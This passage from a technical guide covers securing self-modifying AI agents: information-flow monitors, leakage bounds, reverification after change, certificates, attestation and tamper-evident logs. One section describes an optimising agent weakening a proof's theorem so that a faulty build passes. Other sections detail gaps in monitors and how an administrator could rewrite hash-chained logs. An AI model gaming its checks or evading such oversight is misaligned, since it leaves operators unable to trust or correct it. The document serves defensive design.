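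DSCC can catch a flow that no single policy mentions. It rejects the combination of the file reader and the upload tool because a general rule bars combining Confidential data with outbound tools, even if the file reader's policy doesn't mention uploads and the upload tool's policy doesn't mention customers. The monotonicity invariant alone would not be enough, because it only requires that the merged policy never loosen, and a policy that never changes meets that requirement.

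The merge includes only controls that at least one policy lists, and a tool with no listed zones may run in any zone. An agent-written tool with an almost empty policy therefore satisfies the invariant without restricting anything.

The second phase also has a gap. Suppose the operator rates both the file reader and the upload tool as Public, and labels `customers.csv` Confidential but doesn't set the optional ban. The first phase accepts the session. When the agent reads the file, *C* correctly rises to Confidential. But all three of the paper's run-time checks test for a ban, and none tests *C*, so the upload goes ahead. Repeating the first phase's rule about Confidential data before each outbound call would close this gap.

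Data that become sensitive only in combination are harder to handle. One tool might return patients' ages and postal codes, and another their dates of admission, with each set harmless enough to count as Public. Together they may identify a patient, but

max(Public, Public) = Public.

Tether's labels and ChainCaps' intersections have the same limitation. The operator has to think of the combination in advance and write a separate rule for it, like Spera's {*u*, *v*} → *f*.

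### Agent libOS's information-flow condition

Zhang states Agent libOS's check on outgoing data as a single condition. For a request *r* to send data *x* to a destination *s*, it requires, in slightly simplified form,

sources(*x*) = *V* ∧ labels(*V*) = ℓ ∧ (clear(*s*, ℓ) ∨ release(*x*, *s*, *V*, ℓ)) ∧ integrity(ℓ) ≥ minimum(*r*).

*V* is the set of exact file and object versions that the data came from. Their combined label ℓ has the highest sensitivity and the lowest integrity (how far the data can be trusted) among them. "Clear" means the operator's clearance of the destination, and "release" means a person's one-time approval. The data must also meet any minimum integrity set for the request, and no approval can waive this.

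If the agent copies `customers.csv` over `report.txt`, the report gets the customer file's label. The runtime then blocks the agent from sending it to the uncleared reporting host, however many tools handled the file in between. Passing the file to a child agent doesn't get around the block, because messages between agents keep their labels. If a person approves sending one version of the report and the agent then edits it, the approval no longer applies.

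An upload must meet this condition as well as the six that Agent libOS applies to every operation. In Zhang's own tests of the full runtime, there were no unauthorised effects in 119 cases and no wrongful refusals in 119 cases. The condition covers only data that pass through the runtime, and it can't stop a cleared recipient from forwarding them. Zhang doesn't claim general noninterference.

### The leakage bound for two agents

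Eisenach and colleagues propose dividing work between two agents, which limits leaks without the need to track data through tools. In their example, a private agent reads a project's source files and sends a question to a researcher agent, which has the network access. The limit of 8*k* bits on leaks follows from a short chain of inequalities.

Let *S* be the source files, *M* the private agent's message of exactly *k* bytes, *E* everything the researcher sends out, and *Z* the public information available to it. The mutual information *I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) is the number of bits that *E* reveals, on average, about *S* to someone who already knows *Z*. If the message is the only connection, *E* can depend on the files only through *M*, and

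*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ *H*(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

The leftmost inequality holds because processing a message can't add information about the files beyond what the message contained. The middle one holds because a message can't provide more information about anything than its own uncertainty, *H*. The rightmost one holds because *k* bytes have 2⁸ᵏ possible values, so their uncertainty is at most 8*k* bits. This argument doesn't depend on the agents' tools, so the bound holds however many tools both agents write, provided that no tool opens another channel.

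The length must be fixed because the choice of length can also convey information. If the private agent may send anything from 0 to 2,000 bytes, the choice among 2,001 lengths alone can carry log₂ 2001 ≈ 11 bits. If the message could arrive at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, its timing can carry about 10 more bits. Shared files and extra messages also count, so *m* messages of *k* bytes each raise the limit to 8*km* bits.

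The bound measures the amount of information and not the harm it could do. Sixteen bytes are enough for a complete 128-bit encryption key.

### False alarms from accumulating labels

A system with one label per session refuses every upload after the first sensitive read, a problem known as label creep. If 5% of the files an agent opens are sensitive and each read is independent of the others, the chance that the session is still labeled Public is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% after 20 reads and about 8% after 50.

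In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how high-sensitivity labels spread through teams of agents, without using a real model. They measured the share of each task's 20 tool calls that took place under such a label. With four sensitive calls per task, this share was about five percentage points higher when all messages went through a central agent than when agents were linked directly. Adding agents also slowed the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread, though no arrangement stopped it entirely. The simulation had no way to lower a label, and it counted every high-sensitivity call as a loss, even one that a real policy might permit.

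Finer labels reduce false alarms but can miss leaks. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls one label per session sound but unusable, because one untrusted web excerpt marks the session's entire memory as untrusted. It instead labels each item in memory separately. This requires working out where each item came from, and an attacker can write text that obscures an item's origin.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which gives each model response the combined label of everything the model received. The paper acknowledges that this may be too conservative and mentions an alternative. The system would find the messages that influenced a response and have the model write it again from those alone, so the new response can have a less strict label.

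*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 400 scenarios and counted 106 false alarms and 92 missed flows. Many of the misses involved data that the agent had reworded or reused in a later session. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, also looks for evidence of flows in the meaning of the text. It raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 flows, so it still can't guarantee that every flow is caught.

Resetting labels between tasks is a simpler remedy. It reduced ChainCaps' false alarms on difficult harmless tasks from 45% to 20%. Resetting is safe only if saved files keep their restrictions and the harness also clears the model's context.

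Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once the label blocks an upload, reading more data cannot unblock it. Their system therefore lets a person or a fixed rule approve one exact call, or a trusted program remove the sensitive parts of the data. The agent can also open a sensitive file in a disposable child session that may return only a value from a fixed list, such as "yes" or "no". The parent session keeps its old label, but sending the child's answer outside may still need approval. In 1,320 test episodes with these protections, no attack succeeded, and the agents achieved 64.2–91% utility. Any program that removes sensitive data becomes part of the trusted base, because if it fails to remove a customer's name, the monitor will still treat the output as safe to upload.

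## Decide what must be verified again after a change

The evidence for the reporting agent now includes a proof that its monitor follows the policy, an analysis of each tool's code, and a contract proof for `weekly_summary`. When the agent edits a tool or the operator updates a package, the practical course is to redo only the results that the change affects, which requires a record of what each result depends on. Redoing everything after each change is also safe but slow, and keeping all the old evidence is unsafe, as the first version of `weekly_summary` showed.

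### Record what each result depends on

For the reporting agent, the record could start like this:

| Result | Depends on |
|---|---|
| The monitor follows the policy | the monitor's code, the policy, the compiler |
| Every effect passes the monitor | the sandbox settings, the kernel, the list of known effects |
| No upload follows a read of `customers.csv` | both results above |
| `weekly_summary` meets its contract | its code, the contract, the contracts of `read` and `upload`, the package versions, the verifier |

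These dependencies form a graph, with an arrow from each item to every result that relies on it. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which deals with hardware assurance, gives the rule for using such a graph. If Δ is the set of changed items, the results to withdraw are

*I*(Δ) = { *v* : a path leads from some *d* in Δ to *v* }.

If the agent edits `weekly_summary`, only the contract proof lapses. If the operator changes the monitor's code, the proof that the monitor follows the policy lapses, and so does the conclusion about uploads, which relies on that proof.

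Keeping the other results is sound only if the graph is complete. *Between Spark and Silicon* warns that undeclared dependencies on the environment break the guarantee. For example, if a tool relies on a package's default setting for redirects and nobody has recorded the package's version, an update could let the tool send data to new hosts while its old analysis still looks valid.

Software can record many of the dependencies automatically. *Assay* (2026) ties each claim about a program to a hash of the relevant files and of everything they import, directly or indirectly. The claim becomes stale if, and only if, something in that set changes, so an agent can check which claims an edit will make stale before making it. The method covers only what the import graph contains, so the operator has to add settings files and outside services separately.

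In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), an agent's stored checks list the exact versions of the objects they depend on, but a model compiles the list from what it has read. A security check needs a more reliable list, such as one the harness builds from the files a tool loads.

Verifiers can trace dependencies inside a proof as well. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) describes a graph query that finds every assumption behind a given result. In one example, the query shows that a postcondition depends on an `assume` statement, which the verifier accepts without proof. An operator can use this query to check that a tool's proof doesn't depend on an assumption the agent added. Other queries find preconditions that no proof needs.

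The graph should also include human reviews. *CausalSmith* (2026), a system that writes and proves research results, records whether each formal statement matches its intended plain-language meaning. When a statement changes, the system marks everything downstream as unreviewed and checks it again. The reporting agent's policy needs the same process when a rule changes, because a review of the old rule doesn't show that the new one means what the company intended.

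The graph must also record which results need several pieces of evidence together. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) gives an example in which one test shows that a system recognises invalid actions and another shows that it commits only actions it has judged valid. Neither test alone shows that invalid actions never take effect. A simplified method that treated each test as sufficient chose too little evidence in 135 of 267 benchmark tasks. All the failures were in groups of tasks that Goswami had built to need combined evidence, so we can infer little from the rate about real software. The mistake would still be serious for an agent, because an operator who kept the proof about the monitor's decisions but lost the proof that every effect reaches the monitor would have no guarantee about uploads.

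### Incremental and compositional verification

Redoing only the affected checks is called incremental verification. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) applies it to agents that design AI infrastructure, and proves that reuse is sound under four conditions:

1. The dependency graph has no cycles, so no proof can support itself.
2. The graph includes every dependency.
3. The system rechecks every affected item against its new statement and context.
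4. It accepts a result only after accepting the results it relies on.

A change that only adds restrictions needs little new verification. If every action that satisfies condition *C* is safe, then every action that satisfies both *C* and *D* is safe too. An operator who adds a refusal to the monitor's rules can therefore keep the earlier safety argument, although the new rule may prevent the agent from finishing its work.

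The savings are smaller when an agent edits existing code. *Learning to Formulate* reports that reuse made checking only 1.25 times as fast in this case. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) tested whether old proofs help a model write new ones. An agent wrote 12 updates to Python functions of at most 17 lines, and GPT-6 Astra tried to prove each update correct, twice with the old proofs and twice without. It succeeded in 14 of 24 trials with them and 10 of 24 without. The old proofs may not explain the difference, since it disappeared for one component when both sets of trials received the same information about a library. Because 10 of the 24 trials failed even with the old proofs, an operator who requires a new proof after every edit should expect some harmless tools to stay switched off.

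For a small system, rechecking everything may be simpler. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls a complete recheck a strong baseline and does not claim that the incremental method is always faster. Either method requires a current proof before any change or effect goes ahead. A system can also use both, with an incremental check after each change and a complete one every night to expose missing dependencies.

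Compositional verification limits how far a change spreads. It proves facts about each part from the contracts of the other parts, without looking at their code. Suppose the old version of a tool requires *P* and guarantees *Q*, and the new version requires *P*′ and guarantees *Q*′. Every proof that relied on the old contract still holds if

*P* ⇒ *P*′ and *Q*′ ⇒ *Q*.

For existing proofs to carry over, the new version of a tool must accept every situation the old one accepted and guarantee at least as much. Suppose `weekly_summary` guarantees that it sends data only to the reporting host. If a new version sends nothing and only returns the text, its guarantee is stronger, so proofs about where plans that use the tool send data still hold. If a new version also sends a copy to `backup.example`, those proofs no longer hold. The harness can avoid comparing contracts by requiring each new version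 to meet the old contract.

### Changing code while its state is live

A running agent has state as well as code. For example, the monitor may have recorded that the agent has read customer data, and a tool may be halfway through a job. Research on dynamic software updating, which changes programs without restarting them, deals with such state. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (2015) describes such an update as a mapping from the state of the old version to a state of the new one. The new version must also work with surroundings that nobody has updated.

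Suppose the operator replaces the two-state monitor with one that uses labels. A proof about the new monitor usually assumes that it starts in a fresh session with the label Public. If the agent read `customers.csv` ten minutes before the update, starting from Public would let it upload the names. The mapping has to turn "has read customer data" into the label Sensitive. In general, if *I* is the old invariant, *J* the new one and *f* the mapping, the operator needs to prove that

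for every state *s*, if *I*(*s*) then *J*(*f*(*s*)).

The usual induction then covers everything after the update. Sometimes no safe mapping exists because the old monitor didn't record enough. The two-state monitor, for example, doesn't record which files received copies of the customer data. The operator then has to restore clean copies of all the files the agent could have written, or label them all Sensitive.

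If the harness replaces a tool while the tool is running, the run mixes old and new code, and neither version's proof covers it. Many methods therefore wait for a safe state, such as a moment when no tool is running. *Live Synthesis* (2021) points out that one earlier method of this kind does not account for the old system's obligations. For example, if the old policy required an audit record after every upload, and the update arrives between an upload and its record, the new monitor still has to write the record.

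Updates can also fail partway. *A Calculus of Consistent Component-based Software Updates* (2010) criticises earlier formal work for neglecting failed updates and the transfer of state. If a monitor's update fails, the safe response is to keep the old version running or block all effects until the new one works.

Agent systems mostly avoid these difficulties by limiting when tools can change. L3M loads a new tool only when the agent next starts. Agent libOS can register one during a run, but it is stricter about long tasks that must survive crashes. The only tool change Zhang certifies during such a task is the activation of a skill, which must be the model's only action in that step. After any other tool change, the task stops until an operator attends to it.

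Restoring an old state is risky too, because it can bring back permissions that the operator has since withdrawn. When Agent libOS starts a new agent from a saved state, it therefore keeps only the saved permissions that are still valid. A monitor, however, must remember what happened after the state was saved. If the agent goes back to a point before it read the customer file but keeps notes it made after reading it, the monitor must not return to "clean".

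### Which evidence survives which change

The table applies these rules to the reporting agent. It assumes that the monitor runs outside the agent's reach and that no tool can alter another.

| Change | Evidence that survives, and why | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool within the grant | Proofs about the monitor and the grant, because they refer to effects and not to particular tools. Results about the older tools, because their code is the same. | The new tool, and any rule or test that relies on a list of tools |
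| Edited tool | Results about the other tools, if the edited one still meets its old contract | The edited tool. If its contract has changed, everything that relied on the contract |
| New dependency | Proofs about the monitor, if the package runs only inside the sandbox | Every tool that loads the package, and the package's installation script |
| New kind of effect, such as sending email | The monitor's decisions about the older effects, because those rules are the same | Whether the monitor intercepts the new effect, whether the policy covers it, and whether older tools could already cause it |
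| Wider grant | Results about what each tool's code can do, because the code is the same | Whether the policy allows the wider grant, and what existing tools and child agents can now do with it |
| Changed policy | Lists of each tool's effects, because they describe the code and not the rule | The translation into formal rules, the monitor's decisions, and every comparison with the old policy |
| Changed monitor or compiler | Results about tools' source code, if they came from separate software. Reviews of the policy's wording. | Proofs about the monitor, the transfer of its state, and everything the new compiler has produced |
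| Replaced model | Proofs that allow the model to request anything | Every result that depends on how the model behaves or what it judges |

Widening a grant can be more dangerous than adding a tool. Before the change, *E*(*m*) ⊆ *G* meant that a tool's effects stayed within a narrow set. The formula still holds when *G* grows, but it guarantees less. For example, L3M admits a version of `weekly_summary` that tries to send data to `backup.example`, because L3M refuses the request only when the tool runs. If the operator later adds that host to the grant for some other purpose, the old tool can send the data without any change to its code.

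A new kind of effect can expose a gap in older results. If the code analyser had no entry for email, it may have passed tools that could send it. Updating the analyser therefore means analysing the old tools again. Metere makes changes to the analyser visible by storing its name, version and a hash of its rules with each result.

### What a new model changes

Metere's proof assumes the model is an adversary that may request anything, so it already covers any request a new model could make. The induction for the reporting agent and SEVerA's guarantee also still hold after a model change, for the same reason.

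Measured refusal rates and attack success rates don't carry over to a new model, and neither do decisions that a model makes while the agent runs, such as Claude Code's automatic review of commands. In VeriGuard, the proof about the policy function still holds after the model changes, but the evidence that the model passes the function the right email addresses doesn't. Rules that a model drafted and a person then approved stay the same whichever model runs the agent, because they are now fixed text.

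An operator who uses a model on another company's servers may not know that the company has replaced it. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Ziling Zhou proposes running recorded prompts again and comparing the answers. If the model gives acceptably similar answers to *n* prompts drawn at random from real use, then at significance level α the share of such prompts on which it would differ is at most

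ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

With 100 prompts and α = 0.01, this is 4.5%. An attacker may need only one prompt in that 4.5%, so the test is useful for detecting a replacement but can't show that the model is safe.

The test also works better for some models than others. With random variation set to zero, Zhou compared repeated answers character by character. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 on average, where 1 means identical answers, but Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169. Answers from different models averaged 0.114, so it is hard to tell a replaced Kimi from an unchanged one.

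### Re-authorise every change, or admit tools within a fixed grant?

Zhou requires a person or organisation to re-authorise an agent after any change to its tools or model. Otherwise, an agent approved for writing code and running unit tests could later add a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials would stay valid under ordinary identity systems. L3M and Agent libOS instead let an agent add tools without asking, because a new tool gets no permissions beyond those the agent already has.

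The disagreement is partly about different systems. If the browser comes with its own network access, it changes what the agent can do, and someone should decide whether to allow that. The same is true of a tool server that runs with all the rights of the host account. If the browser can reach only the hosts in the agent's grant, the operator has already made that decision, as with a typed L3M program.

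Even within a fixed grant, a human review could find problems that L3M's admission checks miss, depending on how carefully the reviewer looks. For example, a reviewer might notice that the original `weekly_summary` opens every file and posts the first lines.

People who face many approval requests may not review them carefully. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and conclude that approving every call is not oversight. The figure suggests that a reviewer who sees dozens of similar requests will get used to saying yes, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

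Zhou's fingerprint also misses new code that the agent runs through a general tool. If the agent is already allowed to run Python, it can save `weekly_summary.py` and run it without changing its official list of tools. Zhou acknowledges that you can't predict what code an agent will execute just from knowing that it can execute code, and recommends a sandbox or run-time monitoring for such tools. Protection for these agents therefore comes from the same kind of enforcement that L3M and Agent libOS rely on.

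### An agent that writes 40 tools a day

Zhou estimates that an agent with 10 tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year, at less than 100 microseconds each. An agent that writes 40 tools every day needs

40 × 365 = 14,600,

about 28 times as many. The computer would still spend less than 1.5 seconds a year on them. The expensive part is human attention. If a person takes five minutes to review each tool, the reviews take

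40 × 5 = 200 minutes,

or 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. The agent also loses access 40 times a day while it waits, unless the operator collects the changes into batches.

Zhou suggests two ways to reduce this burden. An approval can cover a whole category, such as all compatible versions of a search tool, and short-lived certificates can be renewed automatically. Both save time because most changes no longer need a human decision. Something else then has to check the new code, because renewing a certificate doesn't verify the code.

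With a fixed grant, the harness would handle each tool as follows:

1. It stores the exact code under its hash.
2. It works out the tool's effects and checks that they are within the grant.
3. It checks that the tool meets the common contract, for example that it never reads `customers.csv`.
4. It admits the tool if both checks succeed, and otherwise returns the error to the model.
5. If the tool needs something outside the grant, it asks a person.

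If two of the 40 tools need a new host, the person spends 10 minutes on reviews instead of 200 and can look at those two properly. The common contract also reduces the number of checks. By the end of the first day the agent has 43 tools, which form 1,849 ordered pairs (43²), 1,840 of them new. If every tool assumes and guarantees the same invariant, the harness needs only 40 new proofs.

About 10 of the 40 admitted tools would still be vulnerable at the rate Yang and colleagues found before any audit. Automatic admission is therefore reasonable only if the grant is narrow and a monitor enforces the data-flow rules when the tools run. Without such a monitor, re-authorising each tool is safer, and 40 tools a day is probably too many.

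Under this routine, L3M would currently need a restart for each batch of tools, and Agent libOS would stop and wait for an operator after each tool registered during a crash-proof task.

### Run exactly the code that passed the check

Suppose the harness approves `weekly_summary` at 9:00, the agent edits the file at 9:05, and the harness runs it at 9:06. The approval was correct for the 9:00 version, but the harness ran the edited one. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

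Tying the approval to a content hash closes the gap for the code itself. The harness applies Zhou's comparison of fingerprints to one tool just before it runs, so any edit withdraws the approval. The harness must run the same bytes it hashed. If it hashes a file and then reopens it to run it, the agent could replace the file in between. Hashing and running a read-only copy that the agent can't reach avoids this.

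L3M uses such approvals for Makefiles, which list the commands for building a program. Only a person can approve a Makefile. L3M hashes the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts its commands call, and stores the result where no agent can write. Any later edit to these files blocks the build until a person approves the Makefile again. The model can't supply arguments to the approved build, because they could change what the commands do.

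L3M can also divide the work between two agents. One writes and compiles a program but can't run the result. The other receives the compiled program by its hash and can run it but not change it. Compiling may execute code from the project, so the first agent's build still needs its own sandbox.

A hash detects changes only in the data used to compute it. `weekly_summary` can keep the same hash even if an employee adds a new customer file to the folder or the reporting host changes owner. Decisions that depend on such facts have to be made at the moment of the effect. Agent libOS therefore checks permissions, destinations and data sources again immediately before each outside call. If a person takes an hour to approve a request, the runtime repeats its checks on the request and its target before proceeding. Zhang reports an exception to this rule in the released version.

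Some of the gap remains even then, because the outside world can change between the last check and the effect. In Metere's example, a file disappears after the runtime has approved a write to it. An operator can find the mismatch in a log afterwards, but preventing it requires making the check and the effect a single operation.

### Keep the specification away from the optimiser

Some agents try to make their own harness faster or raise its benchmark score. If the harness comes with proofs, as L3M does, the agent can make a faulty change pass the build by weakening a theorem.

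In simplified Lean, suppose the harness contains this theorem:

```
theorem no_leak : ∀ s, Reachable s → ¬ Leaked s
```

In words, the agent can never reach a state in which customer data have leaked. An agent removes a slow check from the monitor, and the proof fails. The agent then changes the statement:

```
theorem no_leak : ∀ s, Reachable s → s.uploads = [] → ¬ Leaked s
```

The theorem now covers only states in which nothing has been uploaded. It is true and easy to prove, so the build succeeds, but it no longer rules out the leak. The agent can do this without bad intent, because it is looking for a change that makes the build pass, and weakening the theorem is often the easiest one.

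The protected specification has to include the theorem's statement, every definition it uses and the list of permitted assumptions. If only the statement were fixed, the agent could redefine `Leaked` to be false for every state, or add an assumption that makes the proof trivial. A hash of all three parts, computed as *Assay* does for a program and its imports, would expose any such edit.

L3M can put the specification and the evaluation criteria under a separate grant that the optimiser does not hold. Whoever holds that grant judges every proposed change, including the assumptions behind its proofs, against the original criteria. L3M helps by labelling each main guarantee with what its proof depends on, which it determines from the proof rather than from the author's description.

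The specification will sometimes need to change. The agent can propose a new version, but it should be treated as a policy change, with a person reviewing its meaning. If the agent can change the code and the specification in one step, reviewers can't tell an improvement from a lowered standard.

### Certification rules for changed systems

Certifiers faced the same question long before agents wrote tools. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a certificate applies to one version of a product. For later versions, the developer follows a procedure called assurance continuity and writes an impact analysis that lists the changes and their effect on the earlier evidence. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. A major change requires a re-evaluation,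 which can reuse the results that still apply.

This is close to the dependency procedure, except that people judge the impact. It suits a product with a few releases a year. For an agent that writes 40 tools a day, it would be more workable to certify the sandbox, the monitor and the admission process, and treat the tools as input to that system. Adding a tool would then leave the certified product unchanged, so it would not need the impact analysis that a new monitor would.

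The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a place at a school. These systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and a new one after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

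A provider could therefore describe in the original assessment which tools an agent may write, the limits of its grant and the checks each tool must pass. The provider would then have a good argument that a tool within those limits is a planned change. A wider grant or a new purpose would be much harder to defend as planned. The Act doesn't mention agents that write their own tools, so regulators or courts may read it differently.

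These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

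Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment also clarified the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market when the obligations begin. Under the Act, such a system becomes subject to the high-risk rules once its design changes significantly. A provider who relies on the grace period needs a record of every change to the agent, including changes the agent made itself.

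## Keep records that an outside reviewer can check

An operator who says an agent followed its policy may have to convince a customer, a regulator or a court, none of whom watched the agent run. Once the AI Act's high-risk obligations begin, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. But Yue Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

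### What a reviewer has to establish

Yue Zhao proposes specifying four things before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The claim "No upload by the reporting agent in November 2026 followed a read of `customers.csv`" is specific enough once the operator adds the policy version, the records and the rule.

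The reviewer then finds the claim contradicted, supported, or undecidable. One authentic record of a violation is enough to contradict it, even if other records are missing. To support it, the reviewer needs evidence that the records cover every relevant action, and each action must conform to the policy. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the reviewer names the missing record.

In a hypothetical example from Yue Zhao, a firm says that a person approves every external email. The policy requires a prior grant that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent sends one email after a user confirms it in the chat window, but the server that issues grants has no record of one for that email. The missing record contradicts the firm's claim if the server's log is complete, since an incomplete log could have omitted a grant. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log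 for that hour, so nobody can tell whether the email broke the policy.

For an agent that writes its own tools, the reviewer needs to know which code ran, under which policy and grant, after which checks and with what effects. Each kind of record answers only part of this:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a particular key issued this record, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the record is true, and who was using the key |
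| Hash of the code | This is the same file, byte for byte | What the file does |
| Grant and policy version | Which limits applied | Whether the monitor enforced them, and whether they were sensible |
| Checker's result | A particular version of the checker accepted this file | Whether the checker misses violations |
| Person's approval | Someone using that account approved this request | Whether they understood it |
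| Log of actions | What the harness or monitor observed | Anything that bypassed them |

A malicious tool can have a correct hash and a valid signature. The hash identifies the tool and the signature shows where it came from, but neither is evidence that the tool is safe.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes one record for each decision. It contains the chain of people and agents whose authority was used, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, the outcome at each enforcement point, and links to related records. The decision procedure always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so a reviewer can rerun it and compare the results. However, Tallam's list of fields omits one input, the state of the session, so a reviewer of the reporting agent would have to work out from all the earlier records whether the monitor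 was in the state "clean".

### Capability-bound certificates

A certificate is a signed statement about the holder of a cryptographic key. Browsers use certificates to identify websites. The version in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* also describes what an agent can do. This certificate contains the agent's identity and public key, its model's provider and version, its limits, an expiry date and the issuer's signature. It also lists the name, version, code hash and permissions of each of the agent's tools. The fingerprint covers only this tool list, while the signature also covers a separate field for the model.

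Suppose the agent asks for a credential, such as the password for the reporting server. The verifier goes through four steps and refuses if any of them fails:

1. It follows the chain of certificates from a trusted root to the agent, checking every signature and confirming that each agent's limits are within its issuer's.
2. It hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the certificate.
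3. It checks that the agent's limits allow this credential.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

On an Apple M2 computer, checking the certificate chain took 97 microseconds, or about 33 microseconds per signature. Hashing a list of ten tools took about 5 microseconds, and comparing two hashes took less than a nanosecond. Adding an entry to the log was the slowest part, at 448 microseconds. The total was about 0.62 milliseconds, while a typical call to a tool server takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

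A successful comparison shows that the verifier received the tool list the issuer approved. If the agent supplies that list, a compromised agent can submit the old one while running a new tool. The harness, or a proxy outside the agent, should therefore build the list from the code it loads. For a closed-source tool, the hash still misses changes in behaviour. Replaying recorded requests, as Zhou suggests, reveals only the changes that affect the answers.

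The certificate also can't correct a bad approval. If the issuer had approved the original `weekly_summary`, the agent would have had a valid certificate while it sent out customers' names. Requiring a new authorisation for each new tool wouldn't change this.

### Remote attestation

A program that reports its own hash can report a false one. With remote attestation, the hardware reports the hash instead. The reviewer sends the machine a random number. The processor hashes the protected program when it loads, then signs the hash and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The reviewer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected program. Because the random number is new each time, the machine can't reuse an old response.

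This is good evidence that a particular program started on a genuine processor of that type. It doesn't show that the program is safe, and it normally covers only what was loaded at the start. If the harness loads `weekly_summary` an hour later, the original measurement stays the same. It makes sense to attest the harness and the monitor, which rarely change, and have the harness record the hash of each tool it loads. The reviewer then has reason to believe those entries because they come from a program whose code the reviewer can inspect.

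Zhou notes that an agent on attested hardware can still acquire tools without anyone noticing, so the agent needs certificates and logs as well. Most online language model services don't provide the necessary hardware, and the reviewer also has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

### Hash-chained logs

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, computes the hash of entry *i* as

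*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ*₋₁, *i*, contents of entry *i*).

Suppose a log has 500 entries and someone removes the name `customers.csv` from entry 200. The entry no longer matches its stored hash. Changing the hash to match would break the link to entry 201, so a reviewer who recomputes the chain will find the change.

An administrator with full access to the database can hide a change to entry 200 by recomputing the 301 hashes from entry 200 to entry 500, which leaves a valid chain with a false history. The administrator can also delete the last 50 entries, because any opening portion of a valid chain is also valid, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out. To detect either change, the reviewer needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source the administrator can't alter. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs. If the operator runs the log,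 the reviewer still has to trust the operator.

In Zhou's log of messages between agents, both sender and receiver sign each record, so the log's operator can't change the record's contents. The operator can still leave records out, but Zhou assumes this won't happen. The paper's claim that no party can delete or reorder records undetected therefore depends on the operator being honest or someone else keeping a copy of the latest hash.

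Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, publish such hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that the operator can't rewrite. The recorder collects events in batches, for example of 100. It hashes the events, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash *M* is left. For batch *t* it publishes

*Rₜ* = *H*(*Mₜ*, *Rₜ*₋₁),

which ties each batch to the one before. To check one event, a reviewer needs only that event's record, the published hashes and seven hashes from within the batch, because seven rounds of pairing cover up to 2⁷ = 128 events.

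The full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events costs $2.30. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different people different histories, with no false alarms. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only when the parties haven't agreed in advance on someone they all trust. For the reporting agent, the operator could simply send the reviewer the latest hash and the number of entries every evening.

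No matter how often the operator does this, an intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite the entries made since the last time and add false ones from then on.

The log may contain customer data. The Flight Recorder encrypts each event's contents under a separate key, so an operator can disclose three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the contents, which lets the operator erase old contents and still verify the chain.

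A chain of records can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness. Yue Zhao's paper proposes comparing the agent's log with one that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must reach, such as a mail gateway's log. The reviewer checks each log for entries missing from the other. Tallam adds that the records must show whether an entry is missing or nothing happened, because a reviewer who mistakes the first for the second will underestimate what the agent did.

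### Recording intent before the action and outcome after it

A crash can separate an action from its record. If the harness logs an upload only afterwards, a crash in between leaves an upload with no entry. If it logs the upload only beforehand, the entry may describe something that never happened. Agent libOS therefore records both the intent and the outcome:

1. Prepare. The runtime works out the exact operation, checks the permissions and stores the intended action in its database. It has not yet contacted the outside service.
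2. Dispatch. It checks the permissions and data sources again and sends the request.
3. Settle. It records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown, then updates the agent's budget.

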